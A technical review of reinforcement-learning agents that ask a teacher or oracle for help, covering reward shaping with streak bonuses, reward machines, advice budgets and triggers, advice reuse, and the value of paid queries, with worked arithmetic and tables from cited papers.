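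| With the streak bonus | 744.9 | 805.2 | Ignore the teacher |

With the bonus, the agent does better by keeping its streak for five more steps and accepting a second failure, so a designer who used the bonus to reduce failures would increase them instead.

A safe streak bonus is easy to construct. With Φ(k) = 10k, the first four successes add 9, 8, 7 and 6 to the reward. Each later success subtracts 4, and breaking a full streak subtracts 40. An agent that continues a full streak forever also loses a discounted total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, so the bonus gives it no lasting reason to protect the streak and only encourages it to build one early in training.

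Other methods require less design work. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, which reduces the extra reward to zero during training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of a state's value as the potential. They prove that this converges for agents that store their values in a table, and report faster training on Atari games.

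### One choice, two rewards

Avraham and Mirsky's agent does not count its consecutive successes. Its table records only the visible state and the choice to ask or not, so the same entry may receive a reward of 50 for one success and 100 for the next. The reward depends on the previous four steps, which the state does not include.

This also assigns part of the loss from a failure to the wrong choices. On a full streak, the failing step earns −0.3 instead of 100, a loss of 100.3. The other 154.8 points are lost over the next four successes, each of which earns 50 instead of 100. Without a counter, this later loss lowers the entries for those four choices, although each of them succeeded. A counter would let the value of the next state include the later loss and pass it back to the choice that failed.

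For example, if the agent fails alone, then asks for help and recovers, it earns 50 for asking. If it succeeds four times with help and then once alone, it earns 100 for the unaided step, even though the oracle's answers built the streak.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each update replaces half of the old estimate, so the latest result has a weight of 50 percent, the one before it 25 percent, and the last three together 87.5 percent. Averaging over many visits instead would remove most of the distortion from the streak bonus, because with random exploration and enough visits, both choices in a state would coincide with long and short streaks about equally often.

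Suppose successes in some state give a reward of 50 or 100 with equal probability. Even after thousands of visits, the estimate would still vary around its average of 75 with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A learning rate of 0.05 would reduce the standard deviation to 4. Noise of 14 points is enough to hide a small benefit from asking, and the policy can switch between asking and not asking after one or two unusual results.

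### Keeping track of the streak

The most direct remedy is to add the counter to the state. The agent can then learn separate values for asking after a failure and asking on a full streak.

A reward machine does the same for a wider range of rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and determines the reward at each step. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Reaching the office earns 1 if the machine is in its "has coffee" state and 0 otherwise. If the agent's state includes only its location, the reward depends on history. Adding the machine's state removes that dependence, so Q-learning works as usual.

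The streak bonus needs a reward machine with five states, one for each value of k. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot count without limit, but here the count can stop at four. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that standard reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards because they output fixed numbers. This does not matter for the streak bonus either, because the counter and the outcome of the step together determine the reward exactly.

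Adding a machine makes the table larger. Avraham and Mirsky divide Lunar Lander into 5⁶ = 15,625 states, and a five-state machine would raise that to 78,125. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the extra experience this requires by using each step several times. After every move, their program works out what the reward and next machine state would have been from each of the machine's states, and updates all the corresponding Q-values. In 60 runs on an office grid, agents trained this way learned much faster than agents that used plain Q-learning on the same pairs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that learns a model of its environment. The agent learns the effects of each action once and uses them for every machine state. On their benchmarks, it needed between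 a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as standard methods.

This shortcut relies on the machine's state not affecting what happens next in the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) covers cases where it does, and shares an observation only among machine states with the same transition probabilities. An asking agent would need similar care. In the problem Cases, a long streak suggests that the network has learned its partner's pattern, so acting alone is more likely to succeed on a full streak than just after a failure. Copying a result from the full-streak state to the state just after a failure would make the agent overconfident after failures.

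Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. In their setup, the location, the machine state and the action determine the reward, so the high learning rate causes no lasting noise if every move has a fixed effect. In Avraham and Mirsky's problems, a counter would remove one source of noise, but the partner's hidden state would still be another.

### Questions without a price

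The reward has no term for asking, so asking has the higher true Q-value if it raises the probability of success by even 0.01 percentage points, unless the answer has bad effects later.

To see how small a price would change this, suppose a question raises the probability of success by one percentage point on a full streak. It prevents a loss of 255 in one case out of a hundred, so the agent breaks even at a price of

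0.01 × 255.1 = 2.55

Asking would not be worthwhile at any higher query penalty. Without the streak bonus, the break-even penalty would be only about 0.5. For an agent with the bonus but no counter, it would be in between, at about 1.0 on a full streak, because the agent's table would attribute a loss of only 100.3 points to the failing step (assuming a failure leaves the agent in much the same visible state as a success).

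In Lunar Lander, the oracle removed a 34 percent risk of failure. That is worth about 17 points even without a bonus, so a query penalty of 2.55 would not have stopped the agent from asking. The lack of a penalty probably explains the 189.7 questions in 200 steps, but Avraham and Mirsky did not test this.

Penalizing each question could stop an agent from asking before it has learned what the answers are worth. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path by trial and error. Without a penalty, agents with a memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. When the experimenters subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, against a reward of 1 for success, the success rate of every type of agent fell to zero. The best policy was still the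 same, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, but the agents stopped exploring before they learned that exploration was worthwhile. Adding a bonus for visiting new places restored learning in all the agents with a memory.

### Which choice the agent tries first

Even with a perfect reward, the agent can compare asking with acting alone only if it tries both. With ε at 0.05, it takes its less preferred option on only 2.5 percent of steps, because half of its random choices fall on the option it prefers.

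The agent made far too few visits to each state in Lunar Lander for that. Training lasted 40 episodes of 200 steps, or 8,000 decisions, so the agent could have visited at most about half of the 15,625 states. It would have taken its less preferred option about 200 times during training. In almost every state, the asking policy therefore depended on the starting values, the tie-breaking rule, and the outcome of the first attempt.

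Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how initial Q-values influence learning. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises an entry when the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with ε at 0.05, using the best possible potentials as guidance. The agent soon found short routes with starting values of 0, but with −1 or 1 it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

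Avraham and Mirsky do not report their starting Q-values. If these were zero, any success would raise an entry and any failure would lower it. The program might also have chosen to ask whenever the two values were equal, since their formula lists asking first. If both were true, the agent would ask in each new Lunar Lander state and succeed, because the oracle's answers prevented every failure. The first update would raise Q(ask) to at least 25 while Q(act) stayed at zero. From then on, the agent would ask in that state except when it explored.

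Such a habit is hard to break. Suppose asking is worth 500 in some state and acting alone is worth 505, but the agent has learned only the value of asking. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for acting alone needs seven updates to climb from zero past 500. If the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of trying to act alone on each visit, those updates take about 280 visits to that state.

An agent that preferred asking everywhere would ask about 195 times in 200 steps under the usual epsilon-greedy rule. If the program instead switched to the other option every time it explored, the agent would ask 190 times, very close to the measured 189.7. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the agent may have asked almost constantly without learning where the answers were useful.

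The Combination-lock results are some evidence against this explanation. In most runs with a teacher, the agent soon asked only a few questions per episode, whereas an agent locked into asking by its first successes would have kept asking often. The lack of a penalty for asking fits both problems better. In Combination-lock, asking gains the agent nothing once the network has memorised the sequence, but in Lunar Lander the oracle could still prevent failures at the end of training. However, the lack of a penalty alone cannot explain how an agent that had tried its second option only about 200 times came to prefer asking almost everywhere.

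High starting Q-values would make the agent try both options without waiting for random exploration. Toro Icarte and colleagues start every Q-value at 2 in tasks where success earns 1, so each untried action looks better than it is until the agent has tested it. For the streak reward, the equivalent would be a starting value above 1,000. But Lunar Lander's table is so large that the agent would spend most of its 8,000 decisions on these first tests.

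Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose Q-values start at the potentials. A potential above 1,000 in every non-final state would therefore also make the agent try both options. It would not determine which option the agent tries first, because Φ(s) is the same for every action and so raises the starting values of asking and acting alone by the same amount, leaving them tied.

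Two more Lunar Lander runs would help separate the explanations. If the agent asked far less often when ties went to acting alone, the first choice would explain much of the asking. If it stopped asking only when the penalty for each question outweighed the failures it prevented, the lack of a penalty would be the better explanation.

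## Spending a limited number of questions to learn faster

Avraham and Mirsky's agent could ask without limit, and in Lunar Lander it asked almost constantly. An advice budget limits how many questions an agent can ask. In most experiments with a budget, the agent can ask only during training, so an answer is useful only for what the agent learns from it. Budgets are usually tiny compared with the length of training, such as 1,000 answers in 1,000 games of Pac-Man, or 25,000 in five million steps of an Atari game. Some experiments renew the budget instead. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), the agent may ask up to 60 questions per episode and also weighs the value of advice against its cost.

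### Oracles that choose when to speak

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let the oracle decide when to give advice. Their oracle is an agent that has already learned the task. It watches a beginner and may name the right action n times. They compare four rules:

- **Early advising:** advise in the first n states.
- **Importance advising:** advise only in states where the choice of action matters.
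- **Mistake correcting:** have the beginner announce its action, and advise only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** do the same, but predict the beginner's action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the gap between the oracle's best and worst Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the actions in a state are worth 300, 290 and 100, the state's importance is 200, the difference between the best and worst actions. That number may be misleading, because a beginner that already avoids the worst action can gain at most 10 points from advice. Mistake correcting gives no advice when the beginner has already chosen well.

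In Pac-Man the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played game. Beginners with a simple description of the game learned much faster even with early advising. A richer description takes longer to learn but allows higher scores. For beginners with that description, early advising made no significant difference, but the other three rules helped, and the best version of mistake correcting spread its advice over about 100 games. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, which favours those three rules over early advising, which has no threshold to tune.

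The beginner's Q-values also had to start low. High starting values would help an agent compare asking with acting alone, but would also delay its return to the action the oracle recommended.

### Why the rules use proxies

Ideally, an agent would ask where the answer would most improve its later learning, but that improvement is a delayed and very noisy reward. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents without advice and ten with 25,000 early answers on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. The answers raised the average final score from 5,748 to 8,132, or about 0.1 points per answer if each contributed equally. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1,500 to 1,900 points. Detecting the effect of one average answer at two standard errors would take more than two billion training runs with that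 answer and as many without it.

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a policy by reinforcement learning to decide when to give advice in Pac-Man. They also found that judging an oracle's advice requires considering the variability of its scores as well as their average. But learning an advice policy from the learner's progress can require many complete training runs. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, add that agents trained together in this way may work poorly with new partners. Their method, like most later work on deep learning, lets the learner choose when to ask and uses a proxy for the value of an answer.

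### Four triggers for a question

An agent that **asks early** queries the oracle at every step until its budget runs out. This helps in deep learning because early experience influences everything the network learns afterwards, and because following the oracle for many steps in a row can take the agent to a distant reward.

**An agent can ask for help when its best Q-value is low.** *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between pegs. If no move has a Q-value above a threshold, an expert makes the next move. The agent asked often in its first ten episodes and then began to play alone.

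This trigger can make the agent ask for help just because it is far from the goal, even when it already knows the best move. The puzzle gives a reward of 100 on the last move and the discount factor is 0.8, so when seven moves remain, the best move has a value of only 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. With a threshold of 50, even a fully trained agent would ask for help on each of the first three moves every time.

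Bennetot and colleagues did not limit the number of questions, and found little difference between helping the agent when it asked and helping it on a fixed schedule. With help on every second turn, the agent took 3,000 episodes to learn instead of 1,000, because the expert's moves kept it away from states it needed to explore.

**Ask when the state is novel.** With a small number of states, the agent can count its visits. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, use a rule from earlier work in which the probability of asking is

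P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n)

where n is the number of visits to the state and v is a setting. With v = 1, the probability is 1/2 at one visit, 1/4 at four and 1/16 at sixteen.

Counting state visits does not work for images, which hardly ever repeat exactly. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the count with a measure based on two neural networks that start with random weights. The first never changes, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output on the states the agent trains on. The second network's error is small for familiar states and larger for new ones. In the version Ilhan and colleagues test, the agent's probability of asking is this error divided by a threshold, capped at 1.

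An agent can ask for help when it is unsure of its own Q-values. Sahir and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a second network that learns the same values as the agent. They run it 100 times on the current state, randomly switching off some of its units each time (dropout), and measure how much the Q-values vary. The agent asks if the variation is above the 70th percentile of recent measurements. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent instead looks through a collection of states, asks an expert about the one it is most uncertain about and stores the answer for later.

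Novelty and uncertainty both fall as the agent trains, whether or not it has learned anything useful. Ilhan and colleagues therefore propose a measure called advice novelty. It uses the same two networks but trains the second only on states in which the agent has received advice, so a state stays new until the agent has asked about it or a similar one.

The experiment used a small grid where the agent had 50 steps to reach a goal worth 1 point. The oracle was absent for the first 25,000 of 100,000 training steps. By the time it arrived, agents using uncertainty or ordinary state novelty had settled on poor policies and failed to learn from it, while the agent using advice novelty still learned from it.

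### How much the trigger matters

When the oracle was present from the start, a budget of 5,000 questions was enough for every trigger on this grid except random asking, which did no better than learning without advice. The random agent asked with probability 0.5 at each step, so it rarely followed the oracle for long. If it otherwise chose randomly among four moves, it would match the oracle's choice 62.5 percent of the time, and would match it ten times in a row in less than 1 percent of attempts. A random agent that asked at every step in some episodes and never in others would be a fairer baseline for tasks like this.

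Early asking performed much worse with a budget of 50,000 questions, enough for half of all training steps. The agent followed the oracle for so long that it collected too little experience from its own policy.

Ilhan and colleagues also trained agents for 1.5 million steps on five simplified Atari games. The table shows the average difference in final score from an agent that asked early.

| When the agent asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
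|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the state is novel | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| When the advice is novel | +20.3% | +17.1% |

Advice novelty ranked first with both budgets, but its advantage over random asking fell from about 15 percentage points with the smaller budget to about 1 with the larger. Even with the smaller budget, its final score was significantly better than random asking's in only one of the five games, Asterix. Ilhan and colleagues also tuned the thresholds for each game at that budget, which favored the novelty and uncertainty triggers over random asking.

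The random agent asked its 50,000 questions in roughly the first 100,000 steps, so as a baseline it does not match the asking rate of agents that spread their questions differently. The comparison still suggests that much of the benefit comes from having advice at all.

### Using one answer many times

An agent can get more from a limited number of questions by storing the oracle's answers and reusing them. Zhu and colleagues did this first for agents that keep their values in a table. When the agent returns to a state the oracle has advised on, it can repeat the stored action under one of three rules: as long as doing so keeps raising that action's Q-value, a fixed number of times, or with a probability that shrinks after each use. All three outperformed advising without reuse in a Mario game and two multi-agent games.

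When states are images, the agent needs to recognise similar ones. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) train a separate network to predict the oracle's answers and use dropout to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The agent asks 10,000 questions at the start of three million training steps. Later, in about half its episodes, it replaces random exploratory actions with the predicted answers when the uncertainty is low.

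| Game | Final score without advice | Early advice | Early advice with reuse | Times reused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

Each question therefore provided about seven to ten further pieces of advice. Many were wrong, but they replaced random actions, so even the advice in Enduro, which was 54 percent accurate, could help. Reusing advice doubled the final score in Pong. In Enduro, it barely changed the final score but sped up learning. These results are averages of only three runs.

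*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) introduces AIR, a method that also uses the same network to decide when to ask. The agent asks the oracle when the network's prediction is uncertain, and otherwise can reuse the prediction. AIR automatically adjusts the threshold for asking based on the uncertainty of predictions that match stored answers. The agent continues to reuse predictions after it has mostly stopped exploring at random.

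Sahir and colleagues compared AIR with other methods in ten runs per game, with 25,000 questions in five million steps. The table shows the average score over all of training, which depends on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

| Agent | Enduro | Freeway | Pong | Q\*bert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 770 | 20.4 | −7.1 | 1,463 | 2,382 |
| Asks early | 819 | 21.9 | −3.6 | 780 | 3,740 |
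| Asks at random | 833 | 19.5 | −4.2 | 1,232 | 2,762 |
| Asks when uncertain | 820 | 21.4 | −4.1 | 874 | 3,739 |
| AIR | 832 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 1,163 | 4,006 |
| Asks when uncertain, with reuse | 822 | 23.5 | 2.1 | 1,200 | 4,047 |

Without reusing answers, an agent that asked when uncertain did not clearly outperform one that asked early in any of the games. In Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert, the agent that asked when uncertain did clearly better when it also reused answers. Sahir and colleagues expected their trigger for asking to beat AIR's, but found no significant difference when both agents reused answers.

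Advice can also hurt performance. In Q\*bert, the agent that never asked had the best average score, and early advice nearly halved that average. The two agents that reused answers overtook the agent that never asked late in training, finishing at about 3,500 and 3,650 points against its 2,680. With only half the training, a designer would have done better without the oracle.

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) improves on a method that reuses answers by grouping similar states into clusters and storing one answer per cluster. In an earlier robot task, that method sorted images of 12,288 numbers each into four clusters. Liang and Cruz use a network to summarise the last 16 states, look up the most similar stored summaries and reuse their answers only if those answers agree well enough. They report faster early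 learning, especially in complex tasks and tasks where the agent cannot see the whole state.

The network learns its summaries by predicting the actions of an oracle that plays the task beforehand. The agent therefore benefits from many oracle actions that do not count as advice, and an experimenter with a strict budget would have to include them in it.

### Skipping questions the oracle cannot answer

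Novelty and uncertainty measure what the agent has yet to learn, but a question is also wasted if the oracle cannot solve the problem. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a small language model that carries out tasks on websites. When the small model fails, it can ask a larger one to try the same task. If the larger model succeeds, the small model trains on both attempts to make the successful actions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

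Before each call, the program looks up similar past failures and estimates the larger model's chance of success:

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the larger model succeeded on past task i and 0 if it failed, and the weight wᵢ is larger for more similar tasks. The program calls the larger model if p reaches a threshold, or if it has too few similar past tasks to judge.

On a sequence of 125 tasks, the small model solved 30 without training. With calls after every failure, it solved 37.5 on average and made 87 calls, of which about 44.5 produced a usable demonstration. With the filter, it made 70.5 calls, got 42 usable demonstrations and solved 38 tasks. Skipping the same number of calls at random would have left about 36 demonstrations, so the filter selected calls better than chance, but the extra demonstrations had little effect on the number of tasks solved. With a different training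 objective, the filter eliminated 21 of 76.5 calls, but the number of solved tasks fell from 44.5 to 42.

### SPARQ: asking when progress stalls

A more direct proxy for the value of help is whether the agent is still improving. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* introduces SPARQ, a rule based on this proxy. The agent tracks its average return or its distance from the goal, and asks for help if this measure worsens by more than a set amount or does not improve for a set number of steps. After each question it must wait before asking again, and it can ask only while the budget lasts.

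The test was a simulated robot arm that had to grasp a cube placed at random on a table. A successful grasp earned 1 point, and a shaping reward guided the arm towards the cube. After 50,000 training steps, the results were:

| Agent | Success rate | Budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Asks at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
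| Asks at every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched the success rate of constant asking with half the questions, but so did random asking, which used slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and had a slightly higher return. Because the two asked at almost the same rate, this comparison provides no evidence that SPARQ's timing helped. The paper also reports that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but it doesn't compare them across repeated training runs, so that difference could be chance.

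The authors attribute the strong result for random asking to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at many moments. Their figures suggest that there were hardly any moments to choose between. The agent that asked at every step used 1.33 questions per success and never failed, so its episodes lasted 1.33 steps on average, and most involved a single decision.

The task is also too easy to rank the methods, since all three agents that asked questions reached 100 percent. Timing might still matter if the agents were allowed so few questions that random asking sometimes failed. The return after the penalty for asking does not show whether timing matters either. SPARQ loses 0.05 points per question, or only about 0.03 points per episode. If the returns in the table are also per episode, that penalty is negligible, and the 4-point gap between SPARQ and random asking must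 have come from how well the arm performed the task.

SPARQ would face a different problem in tasks with sparse rewards. The arm can use its distance to the cube to judge whether it is improving, but an agent that has only its return to go on sees a long run of zeros until it first succeeds. During that time, the "no improvement" condition would almost always hold, so the agent would ask as soon as each waiting period ended, in effect following a fixed schedule.

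## Paying a fixed price for each question

SPARQ's price per question was too low to have much effect on its behaviour. A higher price forces an agent to estimate what an answer is worth, which depends on how often the agent will use it. Advice on a single decision is worth requesting only if it improves that decision by more than the price, while the gains from correcting a lasting mistake can add up to more than the price over many later decisions.

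### A student that pays to ask about films

In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Jiwei Li and colleagues study a program, called the student, that answers a teacher's questions about films and receives a fixed penalty for each question it asks. The student has a list of facts, such as who directed which film, and may ask the teacher one question before answering. In one task, the teacher's wording contains spelling mistakes, and the student can check whether it has understood. In another, the student's list lacks the answer. The student can ask for it, but must recall it when the teacher repeats the question later in the conversation.

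The reward depends on the final answer and on the price c of asking:

| | Student asks | Student does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 1 − c | 1 |
| Final answer wrong | −1 − c | −1 |

A student with accuracy p earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average before paying. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

c < 2 × (accuracy after asking − accuracy without asking)

The experiments used prices from 0 to 2. At a price of 2, even an answer that turned certain failure into certain success would only break even.

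Separate experiments without a price suggest that the value of asking differs widely between the tasks. When the answer was missing from the list, asking raised accuracy from below 1 percent to 88.5 percent, which would justify a price of up to about 1.75. With spelling mistakes, asking raised accuracy only from 74.2 to 80.7 percent, which would justify a price of 0.13.

The asking and answering networks both learn by REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. Li and colleagues trained only the answering network for the first eight of 16 rounds, then trained both together. The student already had some skill at answering when it began learning to ask, so the value of not asking was changing less.

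They compared a good student, which had all the facts and saw no misspellings, with a poor student, which always faced the task's handicap, and a medium student, which faced it half the time. The good student never asked about spelling at any price, but asked for answers when the price was low. The poor student always asked at low prices, and less often as the price rose. The good student stopped asking at a lower price than the other two did, and lost less accuracy when it stopped.

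These results show that the students responded to the price, but they don't show that the medium student asked about the right half of its questions, because it could have reached the same overall rate by asking at random. Li and colleagues also kept the best of five runs for each task, so a typical run may have done worse.

The reward does not account for how asking affects later conversations, and that effect can be harmful. In the experiments without a price, students trained always to ask about misspelled questions answered only 64.3 percent correctly when they could no longer ask, compared with 74.2 percent for students that had never asked.

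### Exploring, exploiting or querying

Vandenhof's (2020) master's thesis, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can query a teacher for a fixed price. Querying is an additional action, so in each state the agent can exploit what it knows, explore an action it is unsure about, or ask the teacher. The thesis's method, VOE/Q, compares these options by the value of information and uses deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network.

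Information has value only if it might change a decision. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) describes how Dearden and colleagues applied this idea to Q-values in 1998. Their agent keeps a range of possible values for each action, and asks how much it would gain by learning the true value of one of them. There are two ways to gain:

- the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the second-best
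- another action turns out to be better than the one that looked best

The value of perfect information is the gain averaged over all possible true values. The agent weighs this against the expected loss from exploring, which is the expected value of the best-looking action minus that of the action it would try.

Suppose action A is known to be worth 10, while B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so trying it instead of A loses 2 on average. Half the time, the agent learns that B is better than A by 6, so the information is worth 3 on average. That exceeds the loss of 2, so B is worth trying. If B were equally likely to be worth 7 or 9, its average would still be 8, but the information would be worthless because B could never beat A.

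Now add a teacher that names the better action for a price c. The table shows the expected total reward when B is worth 0 or 16 and the agent faces the same choice several times. (This is an illustration of the principle, not VOE/Q's own calculation.)

| Times the agent faces the choice | Always take A | Try B first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 13 − c |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 26 − c |
| 10 | 100 | 125 | 130 − c |

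The agent should pay up to 3 if the choice comes once, and up to 5 if it comes twice or more. Trying B once reveals as much as asking does, so the teacher's answer is worth at most what the agent would lose by finding out for itself. When rewards are sparse, as with the ten-step lock, that loss can be enormous, and the agent should be willing to pay a great deal for the combination.

Vandenhof tested VOE/Q on maze navigation and on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. With a teacher available, it outperformed the baselines and collected more reward than standard reinforcement learning did without one. Without a teacher, it still did substantially better than many other exploration methods, so some of its advantage with the teacher may come from better exploration rather than better questions.

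### Rewards the agent must pay to see

In active reinforcement learning, the agent always receives its reward but must pay to see it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point, another evaluation is no longer worth the money, but standard methods can't take its price into account.

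Ordinary Q-learning fails at this problem because the agent soon learns never to query, and then it can't learn anything more about its rewards. Paying to see a reward changes neither the reward nor the next state, so an action's Q-value is always exactly c lower with a query than without one. Random exploration produces only a few accidental queries, and each confirms that querying costs c. Avraham and Mirsky's agent, which paid nothing to query, had the opposite problem.

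Optimism, the idea behind high starting Q-values, also fails. It works in ordinary reinforcement learning because a disappointing reward corrects the optimistic guess. But an agent that treats its guess as the truth has no reason to pay to observe the reward. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true, fails for the same reason.

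*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and walks to the nearer one. Because it doesn't press the button, it never sees the coin's value, so it keeps its assumption and takes the small coin every time. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to find that out.

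### The break-even horizon

Schulze and Evans test their agent on a problem with a query price of 0.5, in which it chooses between two options for a known number of rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, with its own unknown probability of success. The agent starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution over each of these probabilities, which has a mean of 0.5 but gives more weight to values near 0 or 1 than to values in the middle.

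The following arithmetic uses their settings. Without any questions, the agent expects 0.5 per round. Suppose it picks the first option and pays to see the result. A success raises its estimate for that option to 0.75, and it stays. A failure lowers the estimate to 0.25, and it switches to the other option, still at 0.5. Each outcome is equally likely, so the agent now expects

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

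per round. The answer is worth 0.125 in every later round, and pays for itself if

number of later rounds > c / 0.125

A question is worth asking only if more than four rounds follow it when the price c is 0.5, or more than 16 when c is 2. The table shows what one question is worth in a 20-round run with c = 0.5.

| Round in which the agent asks | Later rounds | Gain from the answer | Gain after paying |
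|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 9 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every round of delay wastes 0.125. The argument for asking early holds beyond this example. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent that does not query learns nothing, so in the next round it faces the same decision with less time left to use the answer. A query that isn't worth its price in one round therefore won't be worth it later, and the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove a similar result for problems where the price differs between actions, showing that a learner loses nothing by making all its requests in an initial phase.

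Discounting limits how much an answer can be worth. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 0.125 in every later round, forever, is worth only 0.125 × 9 = 1.125 in total. An agent should therefore refuse to pay 1.2 for the first answer alone, however many rounds remain.

Deciding when to query is less simple when the agent moves between states. It can learn where its actions lead without querying rewards, so Krueger and colleagues note that it is sometimes best to learn the layout first and query afterwards. For example, an agent that discovers which states it can't avoid doesn't need to query their rewards.

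### Why one question at a time is not enough

After the first question in the two-option example, a second has no value by the same calculation. Suppose the first result was a success, so the estimates are 0.75 and 0.5. Another success from the same option would not change the agent's choice, and a failure would lower that option's estimate to 0.5, which ties the two. A success from the other option would raise its estimate to 0.75, also a tie. After a first failure, a second question could likewise produce at best a tie.

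An agent that evaluates each question on its own would therefore stop after the first, even with a million rounds left. But a second question can lead to a useful third. After a success, the agent could query the same option again and, if the result is a failure, query the other one. The second result is a failure a quarter of the time, and the third question then adds 0.125 per round, for an average gain of about 0.031 per round. The expected price is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the plan is worthwhile if more than 20 rounds remain after those two questions.

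Krueger and colleagues use this weakness of one-step estimates to motivate their mind-changing cost heuristic. The program estimates the number m of consecutive queries it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It then queries only if

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current best option)

where α is a setting and the loss covers all remaining rounds. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given price, but it coped better than the others with changes in the price.

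The best number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. After m questions, a typical estimation error is about 1/√m, so over T rounds the agent loses roughly T/√m by choosing the wrong option, and pays c × m for the questions. The sum is smallest when m is proportional to (T/c)^(2/3), so eight times as many rounds justify four times as many questions. The total loss is then proportional to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no learner can improve on that rate in the worst case. If rewards are free to see, the loss grows only with the square root of T, because the agent loses little by trying the worse of two nearly equal options, whereas a paid question costs c however close they are.

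### Planning over beliefs

Q-learning doesn't capture the value of a query because its state leaves out what the agent knows. If the state includes the agent's beliefs, a query leads to a different state, and Q-learning can compare asking with not asking as it would any other actions. With 20 rounds left and no information, never asking is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10. Asking once is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first round and 0.625 in each of the other 19, which totals 11.875.

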